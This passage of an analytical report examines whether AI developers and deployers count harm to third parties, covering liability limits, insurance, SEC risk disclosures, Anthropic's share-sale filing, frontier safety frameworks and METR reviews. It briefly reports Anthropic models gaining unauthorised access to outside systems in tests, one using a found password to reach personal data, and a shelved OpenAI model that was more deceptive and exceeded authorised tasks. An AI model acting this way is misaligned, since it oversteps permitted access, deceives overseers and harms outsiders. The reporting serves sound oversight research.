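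ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, requires a company to consider the results of its impact assessment when it assesses its risks. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on carrying out the impact assessment. The delivery company's assessment should mention the school, but managers still decide how much weight to give the results, so they could record a serious danger to children in one document and a low risk of complaints in another.

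Aviation has a stricter limit, which Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues cite as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The limit is the same for every airline, regardless of how much a crash would cost that airline.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company could also estimate its own losses perfectly and still spend far too little on safety, because it can't lose more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem", where "judgment-proof" means unable to pay what a court orders. Limited liability further protects shareholders, who can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts.

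If a disaster has a yearly probability p and causes harm H, society's expected loss is p × H a year. If a company's assets A are smaller than H, its own expected loss is only p × A.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1,000 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a disaster | $1,000 billion | $50 billion |
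| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Yearly benefit of halving the chance | $500 million | $25 million |
| Yearly benefit minus the safeguard's cost | $300 million | −$175 million |

The safeguard is clearly worth buying for society, but a company that considered only its own finances would reject it, even if its managers hid nothing and made no mistakes. The safeguard would be worthwhile for the company only if a disaster would cost it at least $400 billion ($200 million / 0.0005).

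The problem is even worse for safeguards that limit a disaster instead of preventing it. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would leave the annual chance of disaster at 0.1% but reduce the harm from $1,000 billion to $100 billion. The system would be worth $900 million a year to society but nothing to the company, because it would go bankrupt either way. These safeguards are the barriers on the right of the bow-tie diagram, including the ones that protect people outside the site.

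The example assumes that owners care only about money. Many people who work at AI developers say they worry about catastrophe for its own sake, and a large enough disaster could kill them and their families too. The problem is also smaller for richer companies. A company worth more than $400 billion would buy the $200 million safeguard, unless it had put the dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets of its own.

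Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If it stood to lose only that sum, the safeguard would be worth about $66 million a year to it. The safeguard would actually be worth more, because shareholders would also lose the value of the business beyond its cash. But that value depends on future profits, and after a catastrophe it might be worth very little to the victims.

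### Can the law make companies pay?

A company can end up paying heavily for harm to outsiders, as BP did after the Deepwater Horizon spill. By 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up, compensation and penalties. American law at the time capped an offshore operator's liability for economic damage at $75 million, though the cap didn't cover clean-up costs or apply in cases such as gross negligence. BP agreed not to rely on it.

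BP was rich enough to pay and survive, so it wasn't judgment-proof. But the prospect of such a large bill doesn't seem to have influenced the people planning the well. They estimated that losing control of it would cost $1 million to $3 million, which was more than 20,000 times too low. Liability can only make people more careful if they consider the possibility of such a disaster when they assess the risk.

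Fines and compensation also come out of the same assets. In the worked example, a company already expects a disaster to cost it all of its $50 billion, so neither a larger fine nor damage to its reputation would change its decision. For smaller harms, though, reputation can be a strong reason to take care, as long as the public can tell which company was responsible.

Managers can be sent to prison even if their company is bankrupt, but nobody went to prison for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP pleaded guilty to criminal charges, including 11 counts of manslaughter, and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. Prosecutors also charged two of its rig supervisors with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. It is hard to prove that one person committed a crime when a disaster has many causes at different levels of a company. The managers who set the budget may be harder to convict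 than the staff who misread the last test of the well.

### Can insurance fill the gap?

Insurance might help by making someone with more money responsible for the harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door, though its owner gets no reward for that. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood would benefit from fewer fires in every house, so it has more reason than a single owner to invest in prevention.

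Suppose the law required the company in the worked example to insure against the full $1,000 billion. A premium that just covered the expected harm would be $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The company would save $500 million in premiums by spending $200 million on the safeguard. It would save this money only if the insurer could check that the safeguard was effective and adjusted the premium.

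Partial insurance would do much less. If the company had to buy $100 billion of cover in addition to risking its own $50 billion, the safeguard would save the company and its insurer a combined total of only $75 million a year. The safeguard would pay for itself only if they had at least $400 billion at stake between them.

Insurers may not be willing to sell that much cover. In October 2026, before a planned public share sale, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

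Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller sum than a worst-case disaster could cost. Compulsory insurance has limits even in nuclear power, where it is well established. American reactor operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at about that amount.

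Some insurers are trying to avoid covering damage caused by AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS argues that many businesses can't do what they can't insure, so the exclusions might stop some risky uses of AI. But if a small company goes ahead without cover, it may have no money to compensate the people it harms.

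The market for AI insurance may improve. Semafor, a news site, compares AI with cyberattacks, which caused insurers heavy losses in the 2010s because they had little past data. Insurers adapted by raising premiums, using better data and covering less. Covering less protects insurers but leaves more of the harm with companies and their victims. Liability insurance also covers only what a company legally owes, so if victims can't sue, their losses don't affect the premium.

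### What companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade on American markets must disclose their material risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. These filings are public, and a company can face legal action for misleading statements, so they are among the most reliable evidence of which AI risks companies take seriously.

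Most large American companies now list AI as a risk in their filings. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports a later count of 83% for 2025. In the earlier count, the most common concern was the company's reputation, which 38% mentioned (Fortune, 2025).

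In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies. By 2024, 43% of the companies mentioned AI as a risk, up from 4% in 2020. The researchers then read 444 statements from 50 companies and found that legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies also increasingly mentioned dangers to society, such as fraud and cyberattacks, but many statements were vague or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risks.

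In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their AI went on to cause. They sorted each of 1,901 recorded incidents into one of 24 risk types, then checked whether the company responsible had mentioned that type in its filings before the incident and whether it did so in the next filing afterwards. In half of the cases, the company did neither.

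The gap was much larger for some harms than others. Companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, where AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include damage to the news media, democracy and the distribution of power.

Two incidents from November 2024 show how a company can disclose a risk to its users but leave out a risk to third parties. Google's chatbot, Gemini, told one of its users, a student, to die. Changes to Google's search algorithms also altered what people saw when they searched, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed the first type of risk both before and after the incident, but it never disclosed the second.

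These figures don't directly compare harm to users with harm to third parties. For example, a pedestrian hit by a faulty self-driving car would be a third party, but the accident would count as a system failure. The result also depends on how broad the categories are. With seven broad types of risk instead of 24, the share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 50% to 42%. It was still 26% when a mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure.

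The study may overstate how much companies disclose, because it counted a risk as disclosed if the filing mentioned the type of harm, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. They could honestly say that the rest didn't matter to investors, which is the problem with using investors' interests to decide which harms to count.

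Supporters of the current rule argue that serious harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales, so investors will want to know about it. The alternative, double materiality, also requires companies to report harm to people even if it never costs the company money. European reporting standards take this approach for ten topics, including workers and climate change, but Allmendinger and colleagues note that none of them specifically covers AI.

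Disclosure can change how companies behave. There is evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But disclosure can also become less informative as it becomes routine. Companies that disclosed cyber risks were once more likely to suffer a breach later, but this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to mention the risk whether or not they were especially exposed. The same could happen to AI disclosures now that most large companies make them.

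### How Anthropic described the risks

Anthropic's October 2026 filing is an unusually detailed example of what a company tells investors about harm to third parties. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's share sale, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They include the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

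Many of these harms appear next to their cost to Anthropic. The table gives four examples from Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

| What might happen | How it might hurt Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Models improve too fast for safety measures to keep up | Regulators intervene or its reputation suffers |
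| Another company's AI causes a serious incident | The public turns against the industry and governments impose strict rules |
| Data centres use scarce land, water or power | Regulators impose new requirements or charges |
| A severe incident harms customers and the public | It faces liability, regulatory costs and a loss of trust |

The second row also weakens the argument that reputation will keep developers careful. If one company's disaster damages the whole industry, its rivals bear some of the harm.

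Anthropic describes some harms to others more directly. It warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries and "harm society", and that misuse of AI in biology could do even more harm than the cyberattacks that have already happened. It disclosed real incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. One model used a password it had found, gained administrator access and reached someone's personal information.

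Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers the losses AI could cause shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the filing plays down the danger and complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both critics describe the filing fairly, but its purpose is to inform investors. Developers' frontier safety frameworks are a better source on how they assess catastrophic harm to the public.

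Safety work can appear in a company's risk accounts as a business risk. Anthropic warns that if tests show a model needs more work, it may delay or restrict the release, which could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. This is useful to investors, but the accounts then include the full cost of a safeguard and leave out much of its benefit, because they don't count the losses it prevents for third parties.

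### Companies with a duty to the public

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives outsiders a more formal place in its decisions than they had at BP, whose rules directed the chief executive to consider how harm would affect shareholder value. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors could therefore justify buying the $200 million safeguard by its $500 million benefit to society.

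Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, however, this requirement doesn't give directors a duty to those outsiders, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. Someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models might be able to sue for the injury, but not for the company's failure to weigh their interests properly.

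Anthropic has an additional safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz doubts this is enough, because the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks the trustees are better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

A Delaware public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the public. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than their results. He proposes a "Public Risk Statement" to cover harms missing from the prospectus, drawing on his own register of AI risks. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic content. Only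 the person flagged for fraud is clearly a third party, because the doctor used the AI and the worker helped to train it.

### People who aren't customers

Third parties, such as the grandmother tricked by an imitated voice, may never appear in a company's ordinary records, even if its managers care about them. If the delivery company's vans endanger children at the school, its counts of late parcels and customer complaints may not change.

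Contracts also leave out third parties, because they never get to negotiate with the AI developer. A business customer can ask the developer to promise compensation if something goes wrong, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has disclosed such promises with no upper limit.

Harm to outsiders can still enter a company's risk accounts if they have a strong legal claim. The writers in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement had a claim whether or not they were customers, because they owned the rights to particular books that the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. Their claims were similar enough to bring as a single case, and the settlement came to about $3,000 a book.

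Most people harmed by AI won't have a claim that is easy to bring. If ten million people each lost $20 because of the same system, the total harm would be $200 million, but none of them would find it worth suing alone, and many might not know what had caused the loss. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that harms spread across society go undisclosed because no single victim can hold the company to account. They suggest that public authorities could do so instead. If a regulator could fine the company $200 million on behalf of those ten million people, investors would have a reason to ask about such harms.

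## What do AI developers measure, and whose harm does it cover?

Investor filings show what AI could cost a developer. The largest developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a capability threshold. If developers cared only about harm to themselves and their customers, it should show in these policies.

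### How large does the harm have to be?

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), Anthropic aims to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". The policy is about catastrophic risk, meaning the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. One threshold concerns models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

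OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Google DeepMind and Meta have similar policies. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Developer and version | Size of harm | Main dangers | What happens at the threshold |
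|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Global catastrophe | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Stronger safeguards, with a delay promised only in some situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Safeguards before release at "high", and during development at "critical" |
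| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | A reviewed argument that the model is safe before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Cyberattacks, large-scale fraud, chemical and biological weapons | No release at "high", and no further development at "critical" |

Most of the victims of such disasters would be third parties. An engineered virus, for example, could infect people who have never heard of Claude or ChatGPT. At least in their written policies, developers therefore consider harm to others as well as to themselves. Anthropic promises to explain in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, whereas BP told its chief executive to judge harm by its effect on shareholder value.

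But many serious harms to third parties fall below the thresholds in developers' frameworks. The Tumbler Ridge shooting fell far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of people. If fraudsters used AI to steal $20,000 from each of 10,000 pensioners, the total would be $200 million, about a thousandth of OpenAI's threshold for damage. Developers address such harms outside these frameworks. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and OpenAI has its team that reviews threats of violence.

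OpenAI's framework is also limited to dangers that the company can measure. This is reasonable, because a threshold that nobody can test is useless, but it favours dangers that show up in a laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the framework. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* included harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says this second document explains how the company's practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The EU's code of practice for AI developers lists the same four dangers, so regulation probably helped prompt OpenAI to include manipulation.

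### What do developers promise to do?

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

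Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors who will soon have one can contain the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

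However, every developer can use the same argument. If ten companies each add an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year, each can truthfully say that stopping would barely change the total, yet together they create a risk of almost 10% (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096). Anthropic has partly addressed this problem. It promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

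OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the company generally doesn't say how confident it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its word.

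The thresholds can still have an effect. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert judgement. "Cannot rule out" is a usefully cautious standard. Transocean, by contrast, rated a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon as unlikely because the rig had never had one.

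### Which numbers do developers publish?

Developers report test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The numbers in these and similar publications fall into four groups.

| What the number measures | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Claude Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 benchmarks | Whether anyone uses the ability to do harm |
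| Refusals and misbehaviour | A 65% fall in unsatisfactory ChatGPT responses about suicide and self-harm | What happened to the people involved |
| Strength of safeguards | The share of attempts to trick a model that succeed | How many people try |
| Harm observed in the world | Break-ins at outside organisations by Anthropic's models | Harm that nobody traces to a model |

Capability gets a lot of attention. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied 212 scores, answered a questionnaire and made a member of staff available for an interview (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including one in which the model had to train a small language model quickly. METR's summary for the next model, Mythos 5.2, reported a substantial improvement on tasks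 with checkable answers (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could suggest edits before METR approved the final text.

Such tests become less informative as models improve. According to a blog post on security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer show how much they have improved. The level gauge at Texas City had a similar fault, because it covered only the bottom of the tower. Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in February that ruling out dangerous research ability was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than the company would like.

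Refusal and misbehaviour rates come closer to measuring harm because they track what a model does rather than what it could do. A developer might count how often a model refuses to help with a weapon, or how often an AI agent lies or exceeds its authority in a simulated office. These rates can reveal a danger to third parties if the test includes third parties. A test in which the agent can only damage its employer's files won't show how it treats a stranger whose data it comes across.

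Anthropic promises safeguards at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", separate AI systems that screen chats for dangerous content. When it introduced them in early 2025, it reported that they cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. That large reduction applies only when the classifiers are switched on.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not run its bioweapon classifiers on chats by its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the company's Risk Report. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, and nearly all the chats were presumably harmless. But a test of how well the classifiers block attacks could have given perfect results throughout that time, because it doesn't measure how many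 chats the classifiers check. The count of 133 million chats is a rare published figure for how much use went unprotected. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing a lot it didn't have to.

The smallest group of measures covers harm observed in the world. Anthropic's list of what a Risk Report must contain includes the dangers considered, evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. It has no separate item for harm that has already happened, though the company must include anything else that matters to its analysis. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report follows a similar order, from threat to capability to safeguards to an overall assessment.

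Developers can fairly reply that nobody can track the risk of engineered pandemics by counting them, since a count of zero would be very weak evidence about next year. They could, however, publish more about events short of catastrophe, such as how many people ask a model for help with a weapon and how many get past the safeguards. Anthropic does plan to gather intelligence on threats and pay people who find weaknesses, but without published figures on real attempts, outsiders can't tell how test results relate to actual danger.

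A simplified calculation shows why. For one kind of attack, the expected number a year is

attacks = A × s × c,

where A is the number of people who try to get a model's help, s is the share who get past its safeguards, and c is the chance that someone who does so carries out an attack they couldn't have managed otherwise. Multiplying by the average harm per attack gives the expected harm. Tests of safeguards help to estimate s, and capability tests give some idea of c. Neither can reveal A.

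Suppose 100 people try to use a model for an attack in the first year, 4% get past its safeguards, and 1% of those succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.04. The next year, better safeguards let only 2% through, but a more capable model doubles the chance of success to 2%, and 300 people try. The expected number is now 300 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.12. The changes in safeguards and capability cancel out, so the risk triples only because three times as many people tried. The developer could correctly report in its system card that the safeguards had become twice as strong, and a reader who also knew how much more capable the model was might conclude that the risk hadn't changed.

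The evidence therefore supports the weaker criticism of developers much better than the stronger one. Developers name mass harm to the public as a risk, but most of their figures come from testing models. They publish much less about how many people are exposed to the danger or what happens to them.

### How do outsiders grade the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety policies of 12 companies. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

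They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practices would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices, especially in governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

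Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone could check them. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but neither phrase can be compared with a numerical limit like aviation's. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed, and a company can't set a key risk indicator (a measurable sign of danger tied to a threshold) for a danger it hasn't thought of.

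Stelling and colleagues judged whether commitments were in writing, which doesn't show whether companies keep them or whether the commitments work. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark. A company with weaker models may have less risk to manage, so Cohere's 8% doesn't make it the most dangerous of the 12. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's second framework, so they may no longer describe either company well.

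Companies may also have a legal reason to make vague promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less.

In an Oxford review published in February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues ask why these gaps persist. They examined the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the unsolved problems by cause. In some cases, scientists disagree about what works. In others, AI developers' methods conflict with established risk management, or companies haven't done what people agree they should do.

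The figures on harm are missing for more than one of these reasons. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a reliable estimate of deaths, and learning how might take years. But a developer that already records how many accounts it bans for seeking help with weapons could publish that number now. Ziosi and colleagues offer no solutions of their own, and they warn that a topic with few listed problems may be one that researchers have hardly explored. Two of the SaferAI graders also contributed to the Oxford review, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

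### How fast is too fast?

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the speed of AI progress. If AI systems take over AI research, dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive before anyone has safeguards ready. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it sees that AI progress has doubled in speed, or expects it to, and automation is plausibly a major cause.

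Doubling the rate of progress means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

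METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In Anthropic's example, going from 1.97 to 2 raises the improvement in a year only from 76-fold to 81-fold. The uncertainty matters far more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's later estimate for Anthropic was also about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. In the same example, that range corresponds to improvements from 17-fold to 729-fold. With so much uncertainty, "not yet" was a poor summary, even if the central estimate was honest.

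Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who followed only the system cards of public models would have seen slower progress.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. That worry is legitimate, since faster rivals might make everyone less safe, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important numbers in the field.

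Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. It clarified that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools sped up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. Anthropic says the threshold has proved hard to define, and it published the change with its reasons. Still, if a company keeps adjusting a limit it is approaching, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the changes improve the definition or just suit the company.

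On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic might have made the same decision anyway.

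### Do the numbers change decisions?

Anthropic must get an outside review whenever a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and has substantial redactions, though crossing the threshold doesn't oblige it to stop. Earlier reviews depended more on Anthropic's goodwill. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the METR reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It didn't use that right, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Under the policy, anyone carrying out a compulsory review must be free to publish criticism that reveals no confidential information.

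OpenAI is a clearer case of test results stopping a release. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

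OpenAI gave up a planned release in a fiercely competitive market after seeing bad safety test results, whereas BP's leaders saw bad figures on leaks and repairs at Texas City and still asked for budget cuts. OpenAI's safety tests can therefore affect decisions that cost it money. It is harder to tell whose harm the company had in mind. An agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions could hurt outsiders, but customers would also complain about it. The decision would be stronger evidence of concern for third parties if the model had been excellent for customers and dangerous only to everyone else.

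Pay could also influence these decisions. Anthropic's policy contains eight governance measures, including protection for staff who report violations and a yearly check on whether the company has followed its own procedures, but none ties pay to safety results. Employment contracts might do so, but the policy doesn't require it.

A safety bonus would not necessarily help. BP and Transocean both paid managers safety bonuses based on figures that missed the main danger. If Anthropic had offered its executives a bonus for keeping the speed-up below two, they would have had a personal reason to prefer 1.97 to "roughly two". A bonus for fixing weaknesses found by outside evaluators would be harder to earn by choosing a favourable number. But anyone who owned shares in the company might still gain far more from releasing the next model on time.

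## Who records the harm that deployed AI does to third parties?

AI developers publish little about what happens to people once their models are in use. The organisations that deploy AI are better placed to observe the harm. A hospital knows which patients it sent home based on its software's output, and a taxi company knows where its self-driving cars went. But few deployers have to record harm to third parties, and some of the best figures exist only because a regulator demanded them.

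### What deployers track

Recent surveys of organisations that use AI concentrate on money and output. According to KPMG's *AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), many organisations are still learning to track what their AI costs. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive.

Many organisations can't measure even the benefits of their AI well. *Only 8% of firms track AI impact, Talent Group says* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,505 business leaders and technology professionals in Australia and New Zealand. Only 8% of organisations could track AI's impact with clear metrics, although 53% had made AI part of their workflows or strategy, up from 13% a year earlier. An organisation that can't tell whether its AI is useful is unlikely to know how it affects third parties.

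Spill's *European businesses cannot quantify the impact of AI on their staff* reports that, among European organisations that measure results, just over half track innovation and far fewer track effects on staff. None of these figures covers people outside the organisation. Some deployers may keep good records of harm to outsiders, but surveys about costs and productivity wouldn't reveal them.

An organisation can measure its AI's performance carefully and still miss harm to third parties. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen ten million payments a year for fraud, and the AI wrongly blocks one in a thousand but makes no other mistakes. It is 99.9% accurate, the cost per payment is low, and the compliance team can show that staff followed the approved procedure. It also blocks 10,000 legitimate payments, and if 2% of the affected customers complain, the bank receives 200 complaints. The people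 who were due to receive the money, such as a plumber who can't pay an assistant that week, may bank elsewhere and appear in none of these figures.

### Europe's fundamental rights assessment

The EU's AI Act will require some deployers to consider outsiders before they start. They will have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment for many of the uses the Act classes as high-risk. The duty falls on public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

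The deployer must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it might harm them, how staff will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Those groups can include people who aren't customers. For example, an ambulance service that uses AI to rank emergency calls would have to consider a man who collapses in the street while a stranger phones for help.

This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for this list of high-risk uses, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The digital rights network EDRi welcomes that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that deployers may refer to their data protection assessments, which could become a shortcut. An ambulance service that took this shortcut might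 consider who can listen to the recordings but overlook the patients whose ambulance comes late.

A private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants doesn't have to carry out the full assessment, even though the applicants are third parties. The assessment is also a forecast, so a deployer could complete it properly without ever counting the people its system later harms.

### Why driverless taxis are different

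A cyclist hit by a driverless taxi is clearly a third party, and in the United States the company must report the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required such reports since 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

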